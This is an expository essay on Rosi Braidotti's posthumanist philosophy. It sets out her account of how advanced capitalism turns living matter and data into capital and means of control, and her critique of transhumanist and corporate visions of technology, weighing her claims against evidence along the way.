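# Rosi Braidotti on advanced capitalism, data and the governance of life

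## Who Braidotti is and the ideas her argument starts from

Rosi Braidotti (born 1954) is an Italian and Australian philosopher and feminist theorist, and Distinguished University Professor Emerita at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Much of her later work concerns the posthuman, her term for the present situation, in which neither the old ideal of "Man" nor the supremacy of the human species can be taken for granted. That work includes an account of the present global economy, which she calls advanced capitalism. She argues that it profits from living matter and from information about it, and that in doing so it treats a person, a sheep and a seed as much the same kind of asset. Her account is hard to understand without the philosophy it draws on.

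Braidotti was born in Italy, moved to Australia as a teenager, and studied English literature and philosophy at the Australian National University in Canberra. Her thesis director there, the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd, has written on Spinoza and on the maleness of the Western ideal of reason, and both subjects recur in Braidotti's books. She took her doctorate at the Panthéon-Sorbonne in Paris in 1981, with a dissertation on Michel Foucault's critique of power and its relation to feminist theory. In *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her Tanner Lectures at Yale, Braidotti (2017) names Foucault, Gilles Deleuze and Luce Irigaray as her Paris teachers. Utrecht University appointed her founding professor in women's studies in 1988, and she directed its Centre for the Humanities until 2016.

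The first book that matters for Braidotti's economic argument is *Transpositions* (2006), a work on ethics that gives nonhuman life a central place. She made the argument most fully in *The Posthuman* (2013), restated it in the Tanner Lectures, and extended it to universities and scholarship in *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019). The most recent title, *Posthuman Knowledge and the Critical Posthumanities*, came out in 2025, but its 80 pages grew out of a lecture she gave at Harvard's Graduate School of Design in 2019.

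### Two criticisms and why they converge

Braidotti thinks "human" has never been a neutral description. Her 2013 book starts from Protagoras, the Greek thinker for whom man was the measure of all things, and from Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, a drawing of an ideally proportioned male body inside a circle and a square. She objects that European humanism made one way of being human the general standard and then ranked everyone else by their distance from it, so that being different came to mean being worth less. The standard human is male, white, urban and heterosexual, speaks a standard language and is a full citizen of a recognized state. She calls the criticism of this ideal post-humanism.

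Braidotti herself says the complaint is old. Her examples in the Tanner Lectures include Olympe de Gouges, who wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791 and was later guillotined, and Toussaint L'Ouverture, who tried to apply the principle of equality to the slaves of France's Caribbean colony. One could object that both were appealing to humanism's own principles, and Braidotti more or less accepts this. She counts emancipation among the most valuable parts of the humanist tradition, says freedom is her favourite humanist ideal, and calls her own relation to humanism unresolved. She also distinguishes her position from contempt for people. One of the opening cases in *The Posthuman* is a Finnish teenager who killed eight people at his school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". Braidotti regards this as misanthropy, unrelated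 to philosophical anti-humanism.

Post-anthropocentrism rejects the ranking of humans above all other forms of life, and so it brings in animals, plants, bacteria and the planet itself. Most of the criticism of "Man" came from philosophers, historians and cultural theorists, but criticizing human supremacy also requires biology, earth science, robotics and neuroscience. Braidotti thinks that scholars in the humanities find the criticism of human supremacy harder to accept than the criticism of "Man", because they have to think of themselves as members of a species and answer for what that species has done. She recalls Freud's remark that Darwin had wounded human vanity, and that people responded by disavowing what he had found.

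Someone can accept one criticism and ignore the other. A campaigner for racial or sexual equality may leave the ranking of species unchanged. Extending human rights to animals includes more beings but keeps the humanist individual as the model of what deserves protection, which is why Braidotti rejects it. The most important case for her economic argument is the market, which can trade in human and animal cells on equal terms while doing nothing for the people whom the ideal of "Man" shut out. It would be hard to explain what is wrong with that using the species criticism alone.

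Braidotti uses the word "convergence" because the two criticisms, which have separate histories and which she wants to keep distinct, now meet at a time of rapid technological change and mass extinction. She holds that their meeting produces effects that neither would have had alone, and she warns that scholars who pursue one without the other risk setting up new hierarchies and exclusions. The word also leaves the outcome open, since lines that converge do not have to continue in any one direction. Of the people caught up in the convergence, she writes that "we are in this together but we are not one and the same".

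Braidotti uses "posthuman" in two senses in these texts. The first is a historical condition that is already happening and that one could check. The second is what she calls a figuration, an image of a possible kind of person that is meant to help people think beyond the humanist one. She is open about using both senses, but she does not always signal whether a sentence about "the posthuman subject" is a description or a proposal.

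Braidotti is not a transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings past their present physical and mental limits, while she questions the model of the human that they want to improve.

### Zoe and bios

Braidotti uses two Greek words for life as technical terms. *Bios* is human life as organized in society and recognized by laws and institutions. *Zoe* is the life that humans share with every other living thing. European thought traditionally ranked bios above zoe, so bios came under rules and protections while people could treat zoe however they wished.

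Readers of recent political philosophy will know the distinction between bios and zoe from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, but Braidotti uses it very differently. Agamben writes of "bare life", which is what remains of a person once a sovereign power has stripped away every legal protection, so that the person can be killed. Zoe in his account is a condition of extreme vulnerability. Braidotti objects that this makes death the reference point for all thinking about life. For her, zoe is a productive force, the capacity of living things to organize themselves, reproduce, form connections and change, and it continues beyond the death of any individual. Her "zoe-centred egalitarianism" is the view that ethics should begin with this shared capacity rather than with reason or membership of a species.

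Braidotti's use of the term zoe shifts somewhat. In some places it means only nonhuman life, and in others it means all life, including humans. By 2019 she also applies it to people whom others have treated as less than human. In the Tanner Lectures she extends it further, to a continuum that includes technological networks. Her economic argument depends on the inclusive sense, self-organizing life wherever it occurs, because she argues that something in both humans and nonhumans is exploited for the market.

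### One matter that organizes itself

Braidotti's idea of zoe rests on a claim about what the world consists of, which she takes from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, by way of his French readers. Descartes had divided reality into thinking minds and extended, inert bodies. Spinoza held that there is one substance and that minds and bodies are both expressions of it, a view philosophers call monism. Braidotti reads this to mean that differences, such as those between a man and a woman or a human and a dog, are variations within a common matter, and that nothing in the structure of the world sets one side above or against the other.

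Hegel and the Marxists who followed him thought Spinoza's philosophy was politically useless because it left no room for the opposition and conflict they believed drove history. French thinkers revived it from the 1960s onwards, among them the circle around the Marxist Louis Althusser, and Deleuze, whose study of Spinoza appeared in 1968. They wanted a materialism that did not depend on Hegel's scheme of opposites. Braidotti inherits their version, in which matter is active and needs no outside mind or plan to give it form. In *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2018) calls this position "radical immanence" and explains it as the primacy of intelligent, self-organizing matter.

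In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti adds biology to this philosophy, arguing roughly as follows. Molecular biology has found that living matter organizes itself, which it can do because it carries informational codes such as the genetic code. According to monism, no organism is closed off from the rest, so these codes constantly interact with their physical, social and psychological surroundings. Intelligence, in the broad sense of a capacity to process information and respond, therefore belongs to all living matter, and human consciousness is one instance of it.

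Braidotti's economic argument depends on the premise that living things already carry functional information. If they do, anyone who can read that information can store it, sell it and own it, and it makes little difference whether it came from a patient or a tomato. In her account, capitalists have in effect grasped the same fact about life as the philosophers she draws on, but reached a different conclusion from it.

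Biology supports the claims that cells store and use information and that organisms maintain themselves without outside direction, but calling this "intelligent" is a philosophical choice. Braidotti's claim also varies in scope. In 2013 she usually limits it to living matter, while in the Tanner Lectures she makes the much stronger claim that all matter, including technology, is one, intelligent and self-organizing. Her critics dispute the premise, and it is mostly the stronger version that leaves it open to their objections. The weaker version seems to be enough for her argument about genetic and biological data.

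### Three borrowed ideas about capitalism and power

Braidotti takes her account of how capitalism works from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972; English translation 1977). They argue that earlier societies tied land, goods and people to fixed meanings and obligations. Capitalism cuts those ties, a process they call deterritorialization, and then recombines the land, goods and people through money and accounting, which register only quantities. It can therefore absorb nearly anything, including things that once opposed it. Braidotti describes the result as a spinning machine that produces differences in order to sell them, and her examples include fusion cooking and world music. But she insists that this uprooting changes only quantities, giving consumers more options while leaving the distribution of power much as it was. When she calls advanced capitalism "schizoid" in the short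 essay *Nomadic Subjects*, she is referring to this idea of a system that works through its own contradictions.

Braidotti takes the idea of biopolitics from Foucault, who used it for a form of power that governs a population by managing its births, illnesses and lifespan. She agrees with him that this power fosters and shapes as well as forbids, and that whoever manages life also manages dying. But she thinks the theory needs updating, because Foucault described the administration of human demographics, while present-day institutions also use genetic and other biological data to classify people, seeds and livestock. Donna Haraway, the American theorist of science, had already complained that Foucault mapped a world that no longer exists. Braidotti thinks the main gap in his theory is its focus on humans.

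Cognitive capitalism is the French economist Yann Moulier Boutang's term for an economy whose profits come mainly from knowledge and information. In the Tanner Lectures, Braidotti calls universities its motors and gives the example of the hamburger that researchers at Maastricht University grew from stem cells in 2013. The first one cost $325,000, and she says the price had fallen to a little over $11 by 2017. She sometimes writes "advanced or cognitive capitalism" as if they were the same, but they are different ideas. An economy could earn most of its profits from software and machinery patents without living matter having any special role. Braidotti herself adds the claim that the codes of life are now among the most valuable kinds of knowledge, but that claim does not follow from Moulier Boutang's concept.

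### Cartography

Braidotti calls the resulting theory a cartography, which she defined in 2013 as "a theoretically based and politically informed reading of the present". The method combines Foucault's genealogies, which trace how present arrangements came about, with the feminist politics of location, the demand that anyone who makes a claim should say where they stand in space, in history and in relations of power. A cartography is thus partial by design. It should show where power confines people and where it enables them to act. Braidotti also expects it to come with figurations, images such as the nomad or the cyborg that suggest other ways of living.

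One of the pictures in the Tanner Lectures shows the greenhouses at El Ejido in southern Spain, a triumph of agricultural technology that looks like a station on the moon. Braidotti points out that unregistered migrants pick most of the produce in such places, moving from site to site with the harvest. Her method is to map the technology and the pickers together. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti (2016) likewise refuses to speak of global mobility in general. She distinguishes the migrant worker, the refugee, the daily commuter and the frequent flyer, whom the same economy moves around on very different terms.

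Braidotti uses a cartography to describe who holds power over whom at present, in enough detail to act on. Unlike an economic model, it contains no equations, does not estimate what share of profits comes from biological data rather than oil, rent or advertising, and makes no forecast that next year's figures could refute. Economists may find this frustrating, but her maps also contain many factual claims that can be checked, about what firms buy, who owns which data and who does the picking.

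## How living matter and data become capital and a means of control

Braidotti makes the core of her economic argument in about eight pages of *The Posthuman*. She does not number her steps and often stops to discuss other writers, but put in order they come to this:

1. Firms produce differences in order to sell them, as in the "spinning machine" of her reading of Deleuze and Guattari. Braidotti, in *Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism*, also calls it a "difference engine", which was the name of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Her example of how little freedom the added options bring is a call to the local bank, which now means working through recorded menus or talking to someone on another continent. Calls cost less than ever and take longer.

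2. The technologies behind this economy have merged. She names nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, once separate branches, and calls them "the four horsemen of the posthuman apocalypse".

3. Investors want living matter for the information in it. Her examples are the Human Genome Project, stem cell research and the engineering of animals, seeds and plants.

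4. Collections of information become capital in their own right. She calls data banks of genetic, neural and media information about individuals "the true capital today", with Facebook as a more banal case. Analysts search such banks for types of people worth investing in. This is life-mining, a phrase she credits to the media scholar José van Dijck, and it favours whatever is visible, predictable and exportable.

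5. To a buyer of information, species hardly matters. She is careful here: the market at least blurs the line between humans and other species, and it does so "when it comes to profiting from them".

6. The global economy is therefore already post-anthropocentric in practice, although nobody running it set out to criticize human supremacy. She calls this post-anthropocentrism opportunistic.

The word "information" changes meaning between the third step and the fourth. In the third, it is something a cell contains and uses, such as the genetic code. In the fourth, it is a record about a person, which may come from a blood sample or a list of clicks. A gene bank deals in both kinds of information, but Facebook deals only in the second, and the company can profit from its users whether or not matter organizes itself. Braidotti treats the two kinds as one because in both cases someone turns a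 living being into code and then acts on the code. That seems a fair description of what many firms do, but because the two kinds differ, her philosophy of matter supports only part of her account of the data economy.

### What Cooper and Clough add

The social theorist Melinda Cooper, in *Life as Surplus* (2008), explains how life itself can be a source of profit, in addition to products such as milk and wool. When biotechnologists use cells in production, an organism's reproduction becomes part of the product and is hard to distinguish from invention. Property law has adapted, and patents now cover molecules. Catastrophe bonds also let investors bet on whether a natural disaster will happen.

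Cooper also asks how biologists' theories of growth relate to neoliberal theories of accumulation. Citing her, Braidotti asserts a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of form, between economic and biological growth, and says that it makes power relations cruder than they were in the age of the assembly line. She gives no mechanism for this. She also adopts Cooper's warning that people who oppose the trade in life can end up treating life as sacred, as the right-to-life movement does. Braidotti has reason to worry about this herself, because she writes so warmly about zoe.

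The fifth step needs a common measure, because nobody can trade a mouse's tissue against a patient's without a unit that covers both. Patricia Clough, an American sociologist, supplies this measure by arguing that once bodies count only as information and energy, "equivalencies might be found to value one form of life against another".

Braidotti also makes a blunter comparison, taken from a 2003 newspaper. Each cow in the European Union received $803 in subsidy and each cow in Japan $2,555, while gross national income per head was $120 in Ethiopia and $920 in Honduras. The figures are shocking, but they compare a subsidy with an income, so they are much better evidence of the politics of farming in rich countries than of how a market prices life.

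### The mouse and the hamburger

The oncomouse, a laboratory mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer, was the first animal to be patented. Braidotti takes the example from Donna Haraway, and it illustrates several steps of Braidotti's argument. The patent holder owns a kind of mouse defined by a change in its genome. The mice pass that change on to their young, so they copy the invention by breeding. The mouse is valuable only because its tissue is similar enough to human tissue for research on it to help women with breast cancer. The business depends on a kinship between species that the old ranking of humans above animals played down, and it exploits that kinship by making the mouse ill.

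Haraway calls the mouse her sister and compares it to Christ, because it suffers so that others may live. Braidotti adopts the mouse as a figuration in the same spirit. For her, it is both a victim of the economy she describes and an image of the closer relation she wants between species.

With the Maastricht hamburger, there is no animal to feel kinship with. The researchers mixed the cultured cells with calf serum, and a firm could own a line of those cells and the method for growing it. In the Tanner Lectures, Braidotti reports a steep fall in price without citing a source, but she is more interested in the disgust that the idea of such meat provokes. She thinks vegetarians and ecologists ought to be delighted, and she wonders what exactly people miss once meat no longer comes from a body.

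Braidotti finds laboratory meat equally liberating and problematic, which is typical of her. She describes herself as rather technophilic, but objects to the people who direct these technologies towards profit. She goes too far, though, when she adds that synthetic biology "brings the exploitation of natural resources to an end", because laboratory meat can still depend on serum taken from calves.

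### Why the market is not posthumanist

Braidotti concludes that this economy is "post-anthropocentric in its very structures, but not necessarily or automatically post-humanistic". Firms can stop ranking humans above animals in the laboratory but keep the ideal of "Man" everywhere else. She illustrates this with a photograph of a Starbucks cup printed with the Vitruvian Man. The symbol of man as the measure of all things now decorates merchandise, but it still represents an ideal, that of the customer. Consumers still think of themselves as separate individuals who own what they are, which Macpherson called possessive individualism.

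Braidotti argues that government campaigns against smoking, drinking and obesity ask each person to look after their own "genetic capital", and that as governments dismantle public health services, access to treatment comes to depend on having behaved responsibly. Braidotti (2019), in *Transversal Posthumanities*, calls the dominant practice of today's technological science "analytically post-humanist, but normatively neo-humanist". In health care, this means that researchers study the patient as a set of tissues and risk factors with close equivalents in other species, while the older humanist picture of a free and rational individual is still used to assign blame and cost.

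### From profiling to the sorting of populations

The data that attract investors are also useful to police forces and armies. In the Tanner Lectures, Braidotti says that profiling and risk assessment pick out types of people as targets for investment as well as for security and surveillance. In 2013 she had taken a list of the techniques from Clough that included DNA testing, neural imaging, body heat detection, iris and hand recognition, and "brain fingerprinting", which checks a suspect's brain waves for signs of recognition. Several of these can serve different purposes with little change. For example, a DNA test can predict an illness or place someone at the scene of a crime.

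Clough draws on Deleuze's idea of "dividuals", as opposed to individuals, to explain how such control works. Analysts break people down into measurable capacities and recombine the measurements from many people into statistical populations. The resulting profile indicates what a body can do now and what it might do later. A prison guard wants prisoners to notice they are being watched and behave, but insurers and border officials can use a risk profile to decide whether to cover someone or let them through without that person ever hearing of it.

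Braidotti concludes that because genetic characteristics are unevenly distributed, a system that ranks people by them is discriminatory from the start and "racist at some basic level of the term". She uses Foucault's technical sense of racism, in which power divides a population into groups and fosters the life of some at the expense of others. The term therefore applies even though the system no longer ranks people by skin colour.

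Her evidence, again from Clough, is the public debate about access to HIV drugs and malaria vaccines. She says such inequalities produce an underclass that is "genetically over-exposed and socially under-insured". The evidence does not fully support this claim. People in poor countries went without HIV drugs largely because patents kept the price high, and that did not require profiling their genes. The case does show that the same industry can prolong some people's lives and leave others to die early.

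### Drones and the politics of death

Braidotti criticizes Foucault's account of biopolitics for stopping at humans. Foucault describes institutions that discipline people, but discipline doesn't work on seeds. Braidotti thinks power over nonhuman life works by farming genetic data and by "bio-piracy", the Indian activist Vandana Shiva's word for the patenting of plants and knowledge taken from poorer communities. Braidotti calls this "zoe-politics" to distinguish it from the government of citizens.

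Braidotti blames Foucault less than his successors for oversimplifying death. She says they have studied health and genetic responsibility in great detail but treat death as a single thing that needs no further analysis. She turns to the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe because his account of necropolitics supplies some of the missing detail about death. Mbembe describes wars in which militias, private armies and regional warlords all claim the right to kill, and attackers destroy the roads, power lines and hospitals that civilians depend on. Braidotti extends the term "necropolitics" to the destruction of nonhuman life.

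Braidotti's main example of remote killing is the death of Muammar Gaddafi, the deposed ruler of Libya. On 20 October 2011 (she gives the date as 10 October), French jets and an American Predator drone attacked his convoy near Sirte. The drone had taken off from Sicily, and its operators controlled it by satellite from a base outside Las Vegas. Rebel fighters then caught Gaddafi, beat him and killed him. Braidotti objects that the world's media focused on his bleeding body and paid little attention to the drone. She asks whether a man at a computer in Nevada is a pilot at all, and how he differs from the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

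Men on the ground, not the drone, killed Gaddafi at close range. This fits Braidotti's argument quite well, since she holds that the new wars combine highly efficient machines with raw cruelty to bodies. But it is poor evidence for a link between data banks and killing, because no risk profile was needed to identify Gaddafi as a target. A more useful example comes from a 2012 survey of military robots in *The Economist*, which she summarizes at length. One robot, the size of a briefcase, could use recognition techniques related to Clough's to pick a man out of a crowd, upload his picture and follow him.

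The same survey defended such weapons on the grounds that lawyers watch the video and can call off a strike, and that a robot soldier would not rape anyone or burn down a house in anger. Critics, among them the former American president Jimmy Carter, replied that drone strikes were executions without trial, and some wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Braidotti reports both sides and does not think that drones make killing easy. She is troubled that designers could already leave out the human decision, and that leading universities were helping to build the machines. A weapon that needs no human judgement is post-anthropocentric too, so she does not see moving humans out of the centre as good in itself.

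She also applies necropolitics to refugees. Mark Duffield, a British scholar of development, distinguishes people with the protection of welfare states and social insurance from people without it, and Braidotti sees border controls and detention camps as the places where the two groups meet. By 2017 she was describing the Mediterranean as a liquid grave. Little of this requires genetic or media data, so necropolitics in her use is wider than the data economy, and she never fully explains how much of it the data economy accounts for.

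### What changed between 2013 and 2019

Braidotti's argument in 2013 was mostly about sequencing life and mining the results. Her Tanner Lectures give more attention to making and altering it, through synthetic biology, gene editing and the attempt to revive extinct species. She tells her audience that "writing and editing code is what we do best". She also mentions the Fourth Industrial Revolution in a single sentence. The phrase comes from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who used it for a merging of digital, physical and biological technologies.

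Two years later, the Fourth Industrial Revolution is half of her definition of the present. Braidotti (2024), in *Posthumanes Wissen*, a set of German excerpts from *Posthuman Knowledge*, places humanity between that revolution and the sixth mass extinction, and compares algorithms to Scylla and environmental destruction to Charybdis. She now lists robotics, artificial intelligence and the internet of things alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology. *Rosi Braidotti, 'Posthuman Knowledge'*, a review in Theory, Culture & Society, notes that many of the book's concerns were already in her earlier work and finds the novelty in its treatment of knowledge. That is fair to the book's general outline, but her account of the economy did change.

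The biggest shift is in what Braidotti counts as capital. In the introduction to *The Posthuman* it is the genetic code, and in the second chapter it is data banks. In 2019 she still says that capital today is the informational power of living matter, but she adds that the real capital is the self-organizing power of the converging technologies. She now attributes to machines the vitality she had earlier found in cells. Her account can therefore include companies whose profits don't depend on biology, but "bio-genetic capitalism" becomes a less exact name for it, since the term was meant to give living matter a special role.

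Algorithms also become more prominent. Braidotti's own phrase is "algorithmic culture", which she uses in *Posthuman Knowledge* for the computing that runs through daily life and has produced cryptocurrencies and new worries about privacy. She had already used it in 2016 in *The Amoderns*, where she and Davis discussed the hackers and designers who had left universities behind. The term "algorithmic governance" does not appear in the Tanner Lectures. The similar term "algorithmic governmentality" comes from the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and her co-author Thomas Berns, and was the subject of a seminar that Rouvroy and Stiegler held in Paris in 2014.

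Braidotti also borrows the term "platform capitalism", which Nick Srnicek uses for an economy in which firms run digital platforms and profit from their users' data. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, she treats it as another name for cognitive capitalism and applies both names to the Fourth Industrial Revolution. This usage is loose, because Schwab used "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to describe a wave of technology, while Srnicek was describing a way of making money from such a wave.

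Braidotti is more exact in *Posthuman Knowledge*, where she rejects Srnicek's analysis. She shares his anger at the system's injustices, but objects that he sets humans against their own machines in the traditional Marxist way and ends with the old socialist hope that technology will free people from toil. She thinks he misses what defines the new economy, which is the exploitation of all living systems together with self-correcting technologies, both driven by artificial intelligence. She expects such a system to destroy work itself.

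Work played a small part in Braidotti's 2013 argument. In 2019 she writes about zero-hours contracts, debt, and wages that stay put while money moves quickly around the world. She calls for solidarity among workers, along with a struggle for fair access to technology, but does not expect this to bring the system down. She had already told Heather Davis in their interview that "Capitalism doesn't break, it bends", and that its critics should begin by admitting that they are part of it.

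## Her case against corporate and transhumanist visions of technology

Transhumanists also use the word "posthuman", but for something that does not exist yet. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, uses it for a being whose capacities would go far beyond those of anyone alive today. He describes transhumanism as "an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment" in his article *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, from the same year. Its central belief is that "current human nature is improvable through the use of applied science". Bostrom has in mind longer healthy lives, sharper minds and more control over one's moods.

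Bostrom starts from things most people already accept, such as taking medicines, sending children to school and trying to become more patient. If the aims behind these are good, he sees no reason to stop at the methods people have now. Cancer and dementia are natural too, so he does not treat what is natural as a guide to what is right. In another essay, *Transhumanist Values*, he calls human nature "a half-baked beginning that we can learn to remold". He wants individuals to decide whether to use such technologies, and he wants everyone to have access to them, since he thinks it would be a poor result if only a tiny elite could become posthuman. He also thinks the welfare of animals and of any artificial minds that can feel should count.

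### The individual who owns an upgrade

Braidotti first objects to the idea of the person that enhancement assumes. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson called this idea possessive individualism and traced it to Hobbes and Locke. It holds that a person owns their body and abilities and owes society nothing for them. This suits a market economy, because people who own their abilities can sell them as labour or invest in them. On this view, a better memory is an improvement to private property.

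In an interview with Laurent Standaert, editor-in-chief of the *Green European Journal*, Braidotti objected that the Oxford transhumanists attach their programme to the liberal individual. She thinks this individual is the old humanist "Man", who is European, male and sovereign, and that they plan to make him faster without questioning that model of the human. She would rather people thought of themselves as assemblies of their relations with other people, other species and their devices.

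Suppose a company sells a drug that sharpens concentration. Bostrom would ask whether it is safe, whether the buyer chose it freely and whether others can afford it. Someone who follows Braidotti would also ask what happens to colleagues who now have to keep up, and why the job demands so much concentration. A liberal can ask those questions too, but they do not follow from the idea of a person improving what they own.

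Braidotti's fullest spoken criticism of transhumanism is in a 2021 podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)*. She doesn't want to abolish autonomy, and says that feminists have "repurposed" it. She expresses great respect for the liberal philosopher Martha Nussbaum and accepts that autonomy is the basis of much law and morality. But she prefers traditions that begin with relations, such as Indigenous philosophies and Deleuze's reading of Leibniz.

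Her second objection concerns commerce. Braidotti's *Posthuman Feminism* (2022) opens with *Post Human*, a 1992 art exhibition where a giant figure of a businesswoman in Armani greeted visitors and the works treated plastic surgery, dieting and mind-altering drugs as normal. Enhancement was thus already a consumer good. A later section, "The Transhumanist Delusion", comes directly after her criticism of neoliberal and socialist feminism. She thinks liberal feminism fits comfortably with capitalism, and she objects to the transhumanists' idea of the individual for much the same reason, since being free to enhance oneself in a market largely means being free to buy enhancements.

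She also told Standaert that transhumanists put the posthuman in the future "so as to extract themselves from the reality of the present". Her own examples were already in use, with robots and artificial intelligence working in Amazon's logistics, surgery and the care of old people. Her criticism is fair to anyone who discusses enhancement only as a distant prospect, but less fair to Bostrom, whose argument begins with medicine and schooling.

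### Posthuman analysis with humanist norms

Braidotti's most distinctive objection to transhumanists is that, like the health campaigns she criticizes, they combine a new account of technology with an old morality. She told The Good Robot that their analysis is "totally post-anthropocentric", because they accept that machines are faster than brains, but that their values remain humanist, because they want to improve and protect the human. Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, illustrates this combination. Musk has argued that people will need a direct link to computers to keep up with artificial intelligence, so he accepts that the human brain will lose its supremacy but still wants to restore it.

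In "Transversal Posthumanities", Braidotti finds the same combination among scholars outside Silicon Valley. She names the primatologist Frans de Waal, the sociologist Nikolas Rose for his work on brain research, and the media scholars Manuel Castells and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, argues that devices help to shape moral decisions. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan, which can leave expectant parents having to decide what to do about an abnormality. Braidotti objects that this kind of work neglects power. For the scan, questions about power would include which abnormalities doctors look for, who pays, and what help the parents of a disabled child can expect.

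She calls the combination "internally incoherent", which is too strong, because beliefs about what machines can do don't contradict beliefs about what matters. Someone can accept that a computer calculates better than they do and still value their autonomy. Her better argument is that transhumanists leave out who decides, who gets the enhancement and what it is for.

Bostrom partly answers this by calling for wide access, but he states it as a goal, and a company that sells implants has no duty to pursue it. Even free access for everyone would leave open who decides what counts as an improvement. Some deaf people refuse cochlear implants because they do not regard deafness as a defect, and making the implants free would not settle that disagreement. Braidotti's suspicion of a single model of the human is relevant here because the word "enhancement" implies a scale that somebody has to choose.

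Braidotti also argues, much less convincingly, that transhumanists have no need to speed up evolution because it is already under way, as she says anyone who has played a computer game with a four-year-old knows. Children pick up games quickly because they practise and are not afraid of the buttons. This is an example of learning, and it has no bearing on whether a safe treatment for memory loss would be worth having.

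### From the coffee cup to Mars

Braidotti told the podcast that the Vitruvian Man of the Starbucks cup also appears on the patch astronauts wear on their suits, as the image of humanity beyond the Earth. NASA crews have used the figure, for instance on the Skylab 3 emblem in 1973. She grants that the drawing is beautiful, but she places the ideal it represents at the centre of the transhumanist project. An emblem is weak evidence about who benefits from a space programme, but this one helps her show how easily an old ideal persists alongside new technology.

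She also objected to plans for a colony on the Moon by 2026. She said that technology on Earth was helping to multiply genders, yet the planners would send "a man and a woman". NASA had by then promised to land the first woman and the next man on the Moon. Most observers saw this as a step towards equality, because all twelve people who had walked there were men. Braidotti saw a two-gender system being exported just as people on Earth were loosening it, though a crew list is weak evidence for that.

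Her argument about space mining is better, although she mistakenly describes the law on it as a new international one that Donald Trump passed and Joe Biden confirmed. It is an American law that Barack Obama signed in 2015, and it lets American companies own whatever they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space. In 2020 Trump issued an order encouraging other countries to accept the same principle. The error hardly damages her case that such mining is "advanced capitalism going outside the boundaries of our planet", since presidents of both parties have supported it.

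According to Braidotti, Musk says that the Earth has run out of resources and that he must fetch more from space for future generations. In his published case for settling Mars, Musk argues mainly that a second planet would protect humanity from extinction. Settling Mars for that reason does not require neglecting the Earth. Still, Braidotti is right to ask what obligation the people who plan to leave accept towards those who stay, and she sees "a logic of sacrifice" in treating the Earth as the old model.

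That charge fits the investor Peter Thiel better. The Nation (2025) describes Thiel as a long-standing advocate of cryonics, floating libertarian settlements, colonies on Mars and artificial intelligence as ways for the very rich to free themselves from everyone else. Braidotti's language has hardened too. According to the programme notes of Extrapolate with Rob Hof, a podcast on which she was a guest, she now sees the transhumanism of Thiel and Musk as an attempt by technology oligarchs to replace democracy with hierarchical, enslaved societies.

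Braidotti does not distinguish carefully enough between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Silicon Valley billionaires. On *The Good Robot* she moves from Bostrom to Musk to Silicon Valley "as a whole" in a single sentence, as if they shared one programme. Bostrom's demand that everyone should have access to enhancement is hard to reconcile with a plan for rule by an elite. She could reasonably argue that his ideas are useful to billionaires, but she would need to show how billionaires use them.

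Braidotti has spent decades criticizing humanism, but her opposition to transhumanism has led her to what she calls a posthumanist defence of the human. She imagines a political party of Earthlings who want to stop mining this planet to death, and another of people who want to be rid of their bodies. Between the two, she thinks, being "proud to be just a human" could become a serious political position.

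### Why she is not against technology

"I love technologies," Braidotti told the hosts of *The Good Robot*. She thinks the European left has been wrong to treat machines as the natural enemy of labour. Women and other marginal groups have often found technology liberating, and feminist and Afrofuturist science fiction is full of friendly robots, fellow outsiders who are also not quite human. She invited readers of Standaert's journal who oppose technology to throw away all their devices, and predicted that they would be unable to, because a smartphone is now an extension of the person who carries it.

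Braidotti opposes the way firms own and direct technology. She asks how anyone can allow a new kind of carrot to become private property when a colleague in the life sciences patents it. She suggests a "bio-socialism", and would like progressives to debate whether to create a new food industry based on biotechnology, with moderate prices and open access, or return to ecological farming. She wants free internet access for all, and wants the European Union to redistribute income and break the monopolies of companies such as Facebook, Uber and Airbnb. She is not against markets, but calls capitalism a very bad, unsustainable kind of market economy.

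One of Braidotti's examples of change is South Africa's dispute with the pharmaceutical industry over HIV medicines. In 2001, thirty-nine drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made cheaper medicines easier to import. The government and the activists accepted the technology and fought over its price and ownership, which is the kind of politics she recommends. The case also supports her view that hackers and activists can't do much without support from institutions.

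In *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences*, Braidotti and Fuller write that the posthuman condition connects things in fields from military strategy to machine learning, in ways that are "normatively neutral but loaded with implications". If the connections are neutral, Braidotti needs some other way to tell good uses from bad ones.

### Affirmative ethics

Braidotti draws on Spinoza, who held that every being strives to persist and that its power to act grows or shrinks with what it encounters. She uses two Latin words for power, *potentia* for the power to act and form relations and *potestas* for the power that confines. She distinguishes morality, which consists of rules, from ethics, which concerns how a practice affects people's powers. In the Tanner Lectures, she counts as good whatever increases the capacity to relate to others, human and nonhuman. She counts blockage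 as bad, and it may come from violence, betrayal, trauma or "just intense boredom".

Braidotti's affirmative approach starts from pain and injustice, so it is less cheerful than the word "affirmative" can suggest. In her view, people who have experienced them should try to understand their causes and work with others to turn that understanding into a different practice. This includes refusal, which for her should mean both "I prefer not to" and "I desire otherwise". The *Extrapolate* notes describe her view as closer to stoicism than to forced optimism, and she evidently regards the wellness industry as a nightmare.

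Her test gives plausible answers in simple cases. A seed patent that stops farmers from saving and exchanging seed reduces their power to act and to relate, while a shared seed bank increases it. An implant that raised one person's intelligence would not pass on that basis alone, because one would also have to consider its effects on everyone connected with that person.

Braidotti's ethics gives much less help when gains and losses fall on different beings. Laboratory meat might spare a great many cattle but ruin the people who raise them, and she offers no method for weighing the two. She deliberately leaves out rules because she thinks people use them to protect themselves. That is a respectable position, but two people who accept her ethics could disagree about laboratory meat and have no agreed way to settle it.

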